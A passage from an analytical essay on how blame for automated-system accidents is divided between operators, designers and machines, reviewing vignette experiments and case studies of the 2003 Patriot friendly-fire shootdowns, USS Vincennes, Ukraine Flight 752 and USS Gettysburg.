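The last row deserves the most weight, and its gap of 2.6 points is very small. The fourth and fifth studies used the same kind of article, so the difference between them probably comes from the participants. People also care much more about who made a mistake than about who is human. In other stories from the first two studies, the main driver was right and the backup swerved into the pedestrian. The driver that made the mistake scored about 60 points higher than the other, whether it was the person or the machine.

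Another result fits the crumple zone metaphor better. When a machine was the main driver, participants in the first study gave it 68 points of blame if the backup was also a machine, but only 57 if the backup was a person. In the second study, a fully automated car got 76 points and a machine with a human backup got 60. The machine made the same mistake each time, but it got 11 to 16 fewer points when its backup was a person who also failed. A fallback operator can therefore protect the reputation of automation even without preventing any crashes.

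Awad and colleagues checked whether people simply blame whoever had the last chance to act, and found no consistent pattern. The backup got slightly less blame than the main driver in two studies, slightly more in one and about the same in the other two.

The gap in blame between human and machine was far larger for Robyn than for any of these drivers. The experiments differ in too many ways for a firm explanation, but one possible reason is that Robyn's car detected that it needed help and issued a request to take over, whereas the other cars drove on. After a handback, the automation can seem to have performed as designed, which is one of Elish's conditions for blaming the person. To test this explanation, researchers would have to tell the same story with and without the request.

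### Studies that find more blame for the machine

Several experiments seem to show that people blame the machine more. Liu and Du asked people about hypothetical crashes of semi-automated vehicles. Participants assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer when the automation caused the crash than to the human driver when the driver caused it, according to the Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021). They also wanted more compensation for the victim and judged the crash to be more severe when the automation caused it, whether the crash injured or killed someone. Liu and Du call this "blame attribution asymmetry".

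*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), a study of 198 people, also found that people blamed machines more than human drivers. Each participant read six stories in which a driver's mistake led to a crash. The driver was a human for some participants and a machine for others. Participants blamed both kinds of driver less when the situation was complex.

These results are compatible with those of Awad and colleagues, because the two studies made different comparisons. Liu and Du compared crashes caused by a machine with crashes caused by a person. Awad and colleagues compared a machine and a person who were both at fault in the same crash. People may well think a machine's mistake is worse than the same mistake by a person, and still shift some of the blame to a person who was there to correct the machine, as someone usually is in a friendly fire incident.

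Beckers and colleagues cite several studies of automated cars in which people shifted responsibility from the occupant to the vehicle or its maker when the car had no steering wheel, pedals or switch for intervening. Observers therefore seem to care much more about whether an override exists than about whether the person had time to use it. If so, an operator with three seconds to veto the machine's action may be blamed more than one who has no veto.

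People also judge supervisors by a different standard. In three experiments with 1,811 participants, *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments* examined situations where some harm was unavoidable. Participants judged drivers of ordinary cars by whether they had minimised the harm, but judged people monitoring automated cars by whether they had acted, and viewed those who had more favourably. This standard works against operators on the loop, who are often right to do nothing.

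The way a story describes the machine can also change how people assign blame. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, gave participants a story about dangerous health advice. In one version "Dr. AI" gave the advice, and in the other somebody used an AI system to give it. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, report that the wording changed how people assigned responsibility, especially those with little experience of such systems. They warn that describing a machine as an agent may move responsibility away from developers and towards both users and the machine. Calling a weapon "autonomous" might therefore protect its manufacturer from blame more than it protects its crew.

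Mentioning the developer may reduce the blame people place on the operator. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed a person more than an AI system for the same decision, but they held the user less responsible when the developer had a strong causal role in the story. Press reports that mention the design late, as some of Elish's examples did, may therefore lead readers to blame the operator more.

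### Pilots, drones and generals

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) reports one of the few experiments set in a war. The 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy factory. The pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions.

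Participants rated responsibility on a seven-point scale. They held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. The average rating for pilot and general together did not change significantly, so some of the blame that people withheld from the machine seems to have gone to the general. The general still got less blame than a human pilot would have.

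This shows the public is willing to blame a commander. But the story has no operator with a veto, and if a crew could have stopped the attack, people might shift some of the blame from the general to the crew. The pilot's act is also a deliberate war crime, whereas friendly fire typically begins with a mistaken identification.

It is also unclear how far commanders can escape blame by using machines. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people. Kneer and Christen describe this as consistent with their own results, but in their closest comparison the general bore more responsibility for sending a machine than for sending a man. The results may differ because one experiment measured punishment and the other asked for a rating.

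People can also blame operators for calling off a strike. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises a study about a drone strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. If crews expect to be judged the same way as the human pilot, they have a reason to let a doubtful engagement go ahead.

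Officers, who sit on boards of inquiry, may judge all this differently from the public, but no experiment seems to compare the two groups on blame. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares West Point cadets with the general public, but on whether they trust algorithms too much or too little. In *Trolley dilemma in the sky* (2021), Christen, Narvaez and colleagues put Air Force cadets and civilian students in charge of simulated drones and measured what they chose to do, which is little evidence of how they would judge somebody else's choice.

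### The moral buffer

Automation can also make operators feel less responsible than they are. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, called this effect a moral buffer, a psychological distance that lets people separate themselves ethically from their actions. A computer interface can create it by keeping the victims out of sight, or by seeming to be an authority that has already made the decision. Cummings objected to a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. Another of her examples is APACHE, a hospital system that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it as an aid, but she feared that overworked staff might come to feel that the computer had decided to end life support.

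Her paper reports no experiment, but later experiments give its argument some support. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators, decide whether to attack, and then rate their own responsibility from −100 to 100. The average rating was 69 with advice from an AI system and 75 without it. It was 71 when participants had 4 seconds to decide and 73 when they had 15. These differences were statistically significant but small, and the participants still felt largely responsible. Another experiment with cadets, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), also found that they felt less responsible with AI support, whether the system leaned towards attacking or holding back.

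The effect was larger when operators had no real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. A sound signalled each handback, and ten seconds later participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action. Depending on their group, an AI system let them choose from six, four, two or one of the six possible actions, and they could also reject them all. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they did. People with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six.

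The group with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI system had removed all the wrong options in the earlier rounds. No other group benefited measurably from having fewer options. Faas and colleagues therefore see a conflict between safety and responsibility, because the restriction that improved performance also left people with nothing meaningful to decide. A weapon crew that can only approve or refuse a shot is in a slightly better position, since refusing can save a friendly aircraft, whereas refusing in the study could not save the drone.

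Feeling less responsible may change what people do. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who chose to involve an AI system in dividing money gave significantly less to the other person. The study found that generous people were more likely to involve the AI, which counts against the explanation that selfish people chose it more often. In an armed force, commanders and procurement officials mostly make this kind of choice, since a crew has to use the equipment it gets.

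The moral buffer and the moral crumple zone can exist in the same incident, because the first concerns how operators see themselves and the second how observers see them. An operator may feel that the machine is making the decision and check its work less carefully. After the accident, observers see someone who had a veto and didn't use it. Self-interest probably widens the difference. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* cites evidence that people tend to blame AI when doing so serves their interests. An operator under investigation has an interest in blaming the machine, while the manufacturer has an interest in blaming the operator.

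MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that AI input reduced users' perceived responsibility for racially biased outcomes, so automation can sometimes make its users seem less responsible to other people, as well as to themselves.

There is also a case for holding operators to account. Cummings describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulator made fewer errors caused by relying on the automation, and performed better overall. Expecting to have to explain their decisions can evidently counteract the moral buffer for operators, though presumably only when they have enough time to check the machine's work.

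### Hindsight and real investigations

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A radar track that was ambiguous at the time can look obviously friendly once everyone knows that it was. Participants in the main blame experiments, including those of Beckers, Awad and Kneer and their colleagues, all knew that the story had ended in a crash or a massacre. None of the experiments included a version in which the same conduct turned out well, so they can't show how much of the blame came from knowing the outcome. Kneer and Christen note that such biases tend to shrink when each participant judges both versions of a case, which their participants did not do.

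Hindsight, combined with the timing that Elish describes, may explain why operators get more blame than designers, since the crew's last action usually comes to light long before an old design decision. Hindsight alone would not explain the difference, because a missing gauge also looks like an obvious mistake afterwards.

Participants in a vignette study learn the facts from the researcher, judge alone and in minutes, and have nothing at stake. A court hears experts, who can explain how long a takeover lasts, and must decide guilt or liability by a legal standard. Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient towards carmakers when both driver and car have erred, so they recommend top-down regulation. A gap of 2.6 points in their representative sample is weak support for this prediction, especially as jurors also deliberate and receive instructions from a judge. Members of a military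 board of inquiry may belong to the same organisation that bought the weapon, wrote the procedures and trained the crew. Experiments with online volunteers cannot measure how that affects the board's findings.

*Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* analysed press reports published between January 2015 and August 2025. Distracted driving was a factor in 28.7% of the reported crashes involving cars with low-level automation, and in 9.8% of those involving other vehicles. Automation may make drivers more distracted, as the research on monitoring would suggest, or reporters and police may look harder for a distracted human when the car was driving itself. At least one story clearly fits the second explanation. Awad and colleagues recall that after the first fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot, in May 2016, a rumour quickly spread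 that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but further investigation found no evidence for it.

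## What happened to the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

A similar rumour spread after the first time a US Patriot missile battery shot down a friendly aircraft in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, a report for a Texas television station, reports that another battery heard the two dead airmen were at fault. News stories said they had failed to switch on their IFF. British investigators later concluded that the equipment had broken down without the airmen knowing.

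In 2003, Patriots shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado. Ten days later, they also destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The military does not seem to have punished anyone who fired in either case, although an Army board recommended a reprimand for one officer.

### An automatic mode built for nuclear war

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, where two soldiers sit at radar screens. A command centre at battalion headquarters oversees the batteries. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is "in the loop" and must decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, the operator is "on the loop", supervising a system that can fire on its own. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

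John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's human-factors review of the 2003 shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking one of the prime contractor's engineers where the rules for the automatic mode had come from. The engineer said they had adapted the rules from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s.

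Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran the battle mostly on its own. This was reasonable for a system meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit and missing a warhead would be far worse than wasting a shot. Patriot covers lower and much busier airspace, where it is harder to tell objects apart. Hawley calls its automatic rules "brittle" because they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous tracks. Patriot's automatic mode was also close to all-or-nothing, and gave operators few chances to influence the computer's decisions short of stopping the engagement.

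The number of friendly aircraft made this worse. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, during which Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If Patriot had labelled all nine correctly and mistaken only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have reported about four nonexistent missiles, and nearly a third of its missile labels would have been wrong. The same error rate would hardly matter in a nuclear attack, when almost every track is hostile.

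The Army understood at least some of this when it first fielded Patriot in 1984, and its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scuds, because a ballistic missile arrives too quickly for people to work through each step of an engagement. Hawley heard anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accident followed, and the Army came home very pleased with the system. It may have overestimated how well Patriot had performed. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) cites a congressional investigation which concluded that Patriots had brought down no more than four of 47 Scuds.

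### The Tornado, 23 March

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the crew as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. As they began their descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The symbol on the screen indicated it was heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not answer an IFF query, and the soldiers fired. The missile struck at about 18,000 feet and killed both men instantly.

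The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

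The lack of an IFF reply was already one of the computer's criteria, so the soldiers learned little new when they saw that the aircraft had not answered. The most likely reason for the missing reply was a failed power supply, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown.

The soldiers had few other ways to check the label. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had no access to the wider picture of the airspace. By Douer and Meyer's measure, the soldiers therefore probably had a small share of the responsibility, even though they fired the missile.

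According to the British board, the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report on the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, gives less than ten seconds. The difference is important because, on the illustrative curve from the example of the missile at 27 kilometres, with a median of 20 seconds, 97% of operators would decide within a minute but only 12% within ten seconds. The board's figure is probably more reliable, because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing, in a sentence about ballistic missiles. The two figures might also be measured from different moments.

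If the crew did have a minute, lack of time was not their main problem. The board found that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting would have seemed reckless to them because they believed a missile was about to hit them.

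The board listed eight contributory factors, including the criteria, the rules of engagement, the training, the battery's isolation and air routes planned without regard to where Patriots could fire. None was a mistake by the soldiers, who had followed the rules for self-defence. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. US Central Command, which ran the war, also cleared the crew, finding no negligence and disciplining nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That article attributes the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty IFF and leaves out the Patriot's broad criteria, so its readers might well have thought that the British were entirely at fault.

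### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted someone to take a "second look" before a battery fired. They also wanted to keep automatic mode, in case Iraq launched more ballistic missiles. Their solution was to leave batteries in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. This changed what an order about the launchers meant:

| Mode | Launchers | Response to a track labelled as an enemy missile |
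|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Ready | The battery fires only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Ready | The battery fires unless an operator stops it |
| Automatic | Standby | The battery holds fire until someone makes a launcher ready, then fires unless an operator stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, somebody still has to authorise the shot after the launchers are made ready. Under the new arrangement, making them ready effectively authorised the shot.

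The battalion involved in the second shootdown already had trouble with false missile tracks. Riggs, who was with it in Kuwait before the invasion, saw an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, throw open the door of the operations centre and yell at the soldiers not to shoot. They told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

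Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission over Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on Central Command's summary of its investigation. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and the battalion's command centre also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, detected it and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

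The tactical director, the officer controlling the engagement from the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what would happen if they readied a launcher. The system automatically fired two interceptors.

There was no Iraqi missile. Hawley writes that radar interference had created a false track. In MIT Technology Review, the physicist Theodore Postol suggests that neighboring batteries may have picked up each other's radar signals. The interceptors were a new type, the PAC-3, which uses its own seeker to find the target at the end of its flight and destroys it by direct impact. According to Hawley, the seeker found White's aircraft while searching for a missile.

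According to Central Command's summary, however, the soldiers mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Postol's claim that the Patriots made large course corrections to reach the jets fits Hawley's version better. If Hawley is right, the object on the screen did not exist, and the most obvious check, the track's speed, might not have exposed the mistake, because a false track might have shown the speed of a missile. Riggs reports that an operator could press a tab to see whether a track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but that the interceptors launched before anyone could look.

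Crews did overrule the system on other occasions. Riggs's unnamed sources told him that a battery about 100 miles to the south then saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 in White's flight change to a missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but because they were farther back they had time to examine the data, and they held their fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White saw fifteen missiles on its screen. It had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers did not trust the system and did nothing. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft. If these accounts are accurate, crews could overrule the system, at least once they had learned to doubt it and had enough time.

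### Who took the blame?

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement. The board thought the director had enough evidence to do so after the launch. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning an obvious example of hindsight bias.

He is probably right about the seconds after the launch. According to White's father in NBC News's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* (2004), White reported seeing the two missiles launch and tried to evade them, but they hit him in less than ten seconds. In that time, the director would have had to realise that his order had fired the missiles, doubt a track that two batteries and his own command centre had accepted, and have someone abort the shot. He also had no obvious reason to abort it, since he still believed an Iraqi missile was on its way.

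It is unclear how well the board could know what evidence he had. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working. The Defense Science Board also found that investigators of the friendly fire incidents often had too little data to establish the exact causes.

The case against the director is stronger for what he did before the launch. An officer who controls missile batteries should know which mode they are in and what his orders will make them do. NBC News also quotes Central Command's finding that soldiers violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status", though the summary didn't explain how. In the director's defence, commanders had introduced the standby arrangement at most ten days earlier, and it had turned a routine order into an order to fire. Even if he had remembered this, he might have given the same order a few seconds later, because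 everyone around him thought the missile was real.

News reports could easily obscure the automation's part in this. In the passage NBC News quotes from the summary, the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status", and two interceptors were then launched. The Washington Post paraphrased the summary as describing an order to launch two missiles, so its readers would naturally assume that someone in the command centre had decided to fire.

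The director probably never received the reprimand. In December 2004, a Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that there were no plans to punish the personnel involved, because "no disciplinary action was warranted". The US Army treats a letter of reprimand as an administrative measure, so her statement does not strictly rule one out. However, no published account shows that anyone issued it. White's father, an Air Force veteran, had worried that low-ranking soldiers would become scapegoats for technical problems. He told the Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

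Journalists were also quick to suspect the weapon. Within weeks of the shootdowns, the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* quoted Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, who expected investigators to look closely at the automated engagement mode. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* introduced Patriot as a system that had trouble hitting enemy missiles and also brought down friendly aircraft. White's widow sued Raytheon, and the AI Incident Database lists the case among its reports on the shootdown. Elish found almost the reverse in the coverage of Three Mile Island and Flight 447. A few news stories are no better a sample than hers, but they show that the public does not always hear about operator error first. Patriot's disputed record in 1991 may have made reporters more suspicious of it than they would have been of an airliner.

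The Defense Science Board made the most authoritative criticism of the design. It rated Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But it found that the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were "a poor match" for the conditions in Iraq. Patriot ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This would have made sense under heavy missile attack. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

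The board found two other shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the air defence systems did not share enough information. Asked about the shootdowns, a Raytheon spokesman cited the board and told MIT Technology Review that two of the main shortfalls went beyond Patriot, but he did not mention the one that concerned Patriot.

The tactical director only partly fits the definition of a moral crumple zone. The Army board blamed him for failing to stop missiles that he had almost no time to stop, but he had more control over the order he gave. The recommendation also seems to have had no effect, and he did not become the public face of the accident. The crew that shot down the Tornado fits the definition less well, because two official investigations cleared it.

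Blame did not clearly fall on the designers and commanders either. The published findings criticise the software, the training and the rules of engagement but name nobody responsible for them. The result looks more like a responsibility gap than a moral crumple zone, except that the Army board tried to hold the tactical director responsible. That attempt is hard to reconcile with the Army's other findings. The Army's inquiry is classified, but Hawley quotes it as criticising "rote drills" and describing Patriot as "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

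### What the Army knew and what it changed

Hawley had warned the Army in 1992. While working on another air defence project, he read the research on people and automation and concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He told the people developing the system and its training, failed to persuade them, and wrote a paper setting out the argument. After the Gulf War, the Army put less experienced soldiers in its Patriot crews and gave them less training. When Hawley later showed the paper to the officer who had led the inquiry into the shootdowns, one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that it had predicted everything that happened.

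Hawley is well informed but not neutral. The shootdowns vindicated him, and the remedies he recommends, such as longer training and more attention to human factors, come from his own profession. When he reviewed about 20 years of the Army's formal human-factors assessments of Patriot for his 2007 report, he found no discussion of the risks of supervising the automation or of the inadequate training. He blames his own community for missing these problems, which makes him more credible. A commander who relied on those assessments would not have found Hawley's warning in them, and his 1992 paper remained unpublished until 2005.

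Commanders had less excuse for not knowing that Patriot misidentified aircraft. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had revealed the problem, and that the Army neither fully fixed it nor told crews about it in training. Coyle said joint tests had found problems identifying friendly aircraft as far back as the early 1990s. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army acknowledged that too few aircraft had been positively identified in exercises in the region and recommended running Patriot manually.

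Even the Army's request for a human-factors review focused on the operators. Major General Michael Vane, head of the Army's air defence centre, was worried about their "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". The review became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley's team spent much of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. They traced the operators' shortcomings to decisions that designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The Army had assumed that operators would make up for the computer's known mistakes, but had never tested whether they could.

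The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, acted fastest. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, so Hawley thinks the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against one. Similar limits were still in force in 2017.

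The Army changed more slowly. Its most important step, in Hawley's view, was to accept that the system is not always right. It increased oversight of decisions to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught operators to question the computer's labels. It also tried out a larger coordination centre because it had decided that two people in a van could no longer manage an engagement alone. But it did not substantially lengthen training, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

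Hawley's team also observed a field test of new software that the Army had developed partly to prevent such accidents. Simulated friendly fire was still "all-too-frequent", and the crews were again poorly prepared. The formal request to release the software nevertheless reported that all was well. Army procedure made this easier, because the programme manager had to produce a plan to fix any faulty equipment as a condition of release, but evaluators who found poor training could only inform the commands responsible.

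## Does the pattern hold in other military engagements?

The two Patriot shootdowns happened in the same short campaign, so they may reflect that weapon's faults more than any general habit of blaming operators. Four other attacks allow a wider comparison. An American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, and a second American cruiser shot down a jet from its own strike group in 2024. The fourth was a missile strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab in February 2026. Commanders had planned that strike, so nobody at a console had to act within seconds. This makes it a test of whether Elish's idea applies to anything besides handbacks.

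How much control the people had depends on what the machine showed them, how much time they had to respond, and what they could have known. Blame has to be traced separately, by looking at whom investigators named as the cause, who was punished, and what engineers found wrong with the system.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. The ship had Aegis, the US Navy's automated air defence system, which tracks targets by radar and controls the weapons that the crew fires at them. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They radioed warnings, got no answer and fired, killing all 290 people on board.

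*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reconstructs the decision from the Pentagon's investigation and later studies. The aircraft appeared on the radar at 10:47, and the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire at 10:51. The investigators wrote that he had "an extremely short decision window". Even so, he had about four times as long as the British board thought the soldiers had before they fired at the Tornado, though he was also fighting a surface battle.

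Aegis measured the airliner's height correctly and showed that it was climbing, but the crew told Rogers it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. The mistake probably came from a change of track number. Aegis had first called the aircraft 4474, then automatically changed this to 4131, the number in use on a nearby frigate, USS Sides. It gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land on a carrier. Anyone who still asked for the height of 4474 would have got the height of the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Rogers did not know about the change, and none of the senior officers who could have checked the report against the display did so.

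The Pentagon's investigators concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed". The system could not tell one type of aircraft from another, and its designers had left that to human judgment. Elish gives almost exactly this as a condition for blaming the operator. Bode and Watts argue that the focus on human error in such cases reflects a belief that it is more appropriate to blame imperfect people than to examine the automation. The Navy did eventually examine it, in a seven-year research project that led to the removal of "obvious sources of error" from the Aegis displays. A system that performs as designed can still mislead its crew if the design lets two aircraft use the same number within a few minutes.

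The crew did have some control, however. The Sides had the same radar data through a link between the ships, and its captain held his fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". His specialists recognised its civilian transponder code almost as the Vincennes fired. The Sides was not in the gun battle, so the comparison is a little unfair, but its crew read the same data correctly in the same four minutes. Some analysts treat the Vincennes as a case of too little trust in a machine, the reverse of the Patriot crews' problem. Bode and Watts think that label is too simple, because the crew had never used such a complex system in combat and several senior members were uncomfortable with it.

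The investigators recommended a letter of censure for one officer, who coordinated the ship's air defence, but the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, decided against any disciplinary action. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit for his time in command.

The captain of the frigate USS Stark had fared much worse the year before. He chose not to fire on an Iraqi jet, which then hit his ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy reprimanded him and removed him from command. It also loosened the rules of engagement in the Gulf, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later told Congress that each captain's first responsibility was to his own ship and crew. Rogers therefore had good reason to think his superiors would forgive a mistaken shot more readily than a late one. The participants who blamed a drone pilot more for cancelling a strike than for launching it seem to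 have judged similarly.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's air defence crews were expecting an American attack because Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran for Kyiv just after six in the morning. A Revolutionary Guard unit shot it down within minutes, killing all 176 people on board, and for three days Iran denied having done so.

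The official explanation, given in the Iranian accident investigators' final report of March 2021, is that the unit had moved its launcher and had not properly realigned it with north, so the directions on its display were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport looked like a target approaching Tehran. The operator tried to report it to the command centre, but his message did not get through, and he fired without the permission he needed.

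By the investigators' timeline, the operator fired less than a minute after he first saw the target. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the general commanding the Guard's aerospace force, had said just after the crash that the operator had ten seconds to decide. As with the Tornado, the two figures probably start from different moments. But the shortage of time excuses this operator less than it would excuse someone on the loop, because he was in the loop and needed permission to fire. If time ran out before he got it, the procedure was not to fire. In principle, he could also have suspected the display, because his own unit had moved the launcher. It is harder to say whether he had any practical way to notice the error.

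In April 2023, an Iranian court convicted ten members of the armed forces. The launcher's commander received the heaviest sentence, which news agencies reported as either ten or thirteen years in prison. The other nine got between one and three years. The association of victims' families rejected the proceedings as a sham that protected senior officials, and wanted to know who had left the airspace open to airliners that night. A Canadian government team had made the same criticism in June 2021, although it found no evidence that Iran had planned to shoot down the aircraft.

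Of the four cases, this one has the harshest known punishment, and most of it fell on a man close to the launch button. But it's an awkward example of a moral crumple zone. People had set up the automation wrongly, so it did not fail by itself, and if the official account is true, the man who fired broke an explicit rule. That account comes from a state with every reason to blame someone as low in the chain of command as possible, and outsiders could not check most of it.

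In the experiments on blame, participants mostly judged a driver or pilot more harshly than people further removed from the controls. But relatives of those killed on Flight 752 blamed the superiors of the man who fired rather than the man himself, and Nathan White's father did not blame the Patriot soldiers either. The families had years to learn about what happened, compared with a few minutes for the participants.

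### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, thirty-six years after the Vincennes incident, the crew of another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired at both. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was protecting in the Red Sea from drones and missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, describes how the first jet's crew watched the missile launch and assumed it was meant for a Houthi weapon, until it turned towards them. They ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times.

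Two systems that should have identified the jets had been failing for weeks. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had several intermittent faults, and its display was sometimes out of date. The watch did not know that the IFF was not working when the jets came back. The jets therefore appeared as "unknown" on the cruiser, and the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. This was worse than a handback in one respect, because the systems failed without alerting the watch that it had to rely on its own judgment.

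Much else went wrong that night. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the watch was changing over, that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and that an early-warning aircraft's radar had malfunctioned. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser had no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and some of its watch team did not know when the aircraft were due back.

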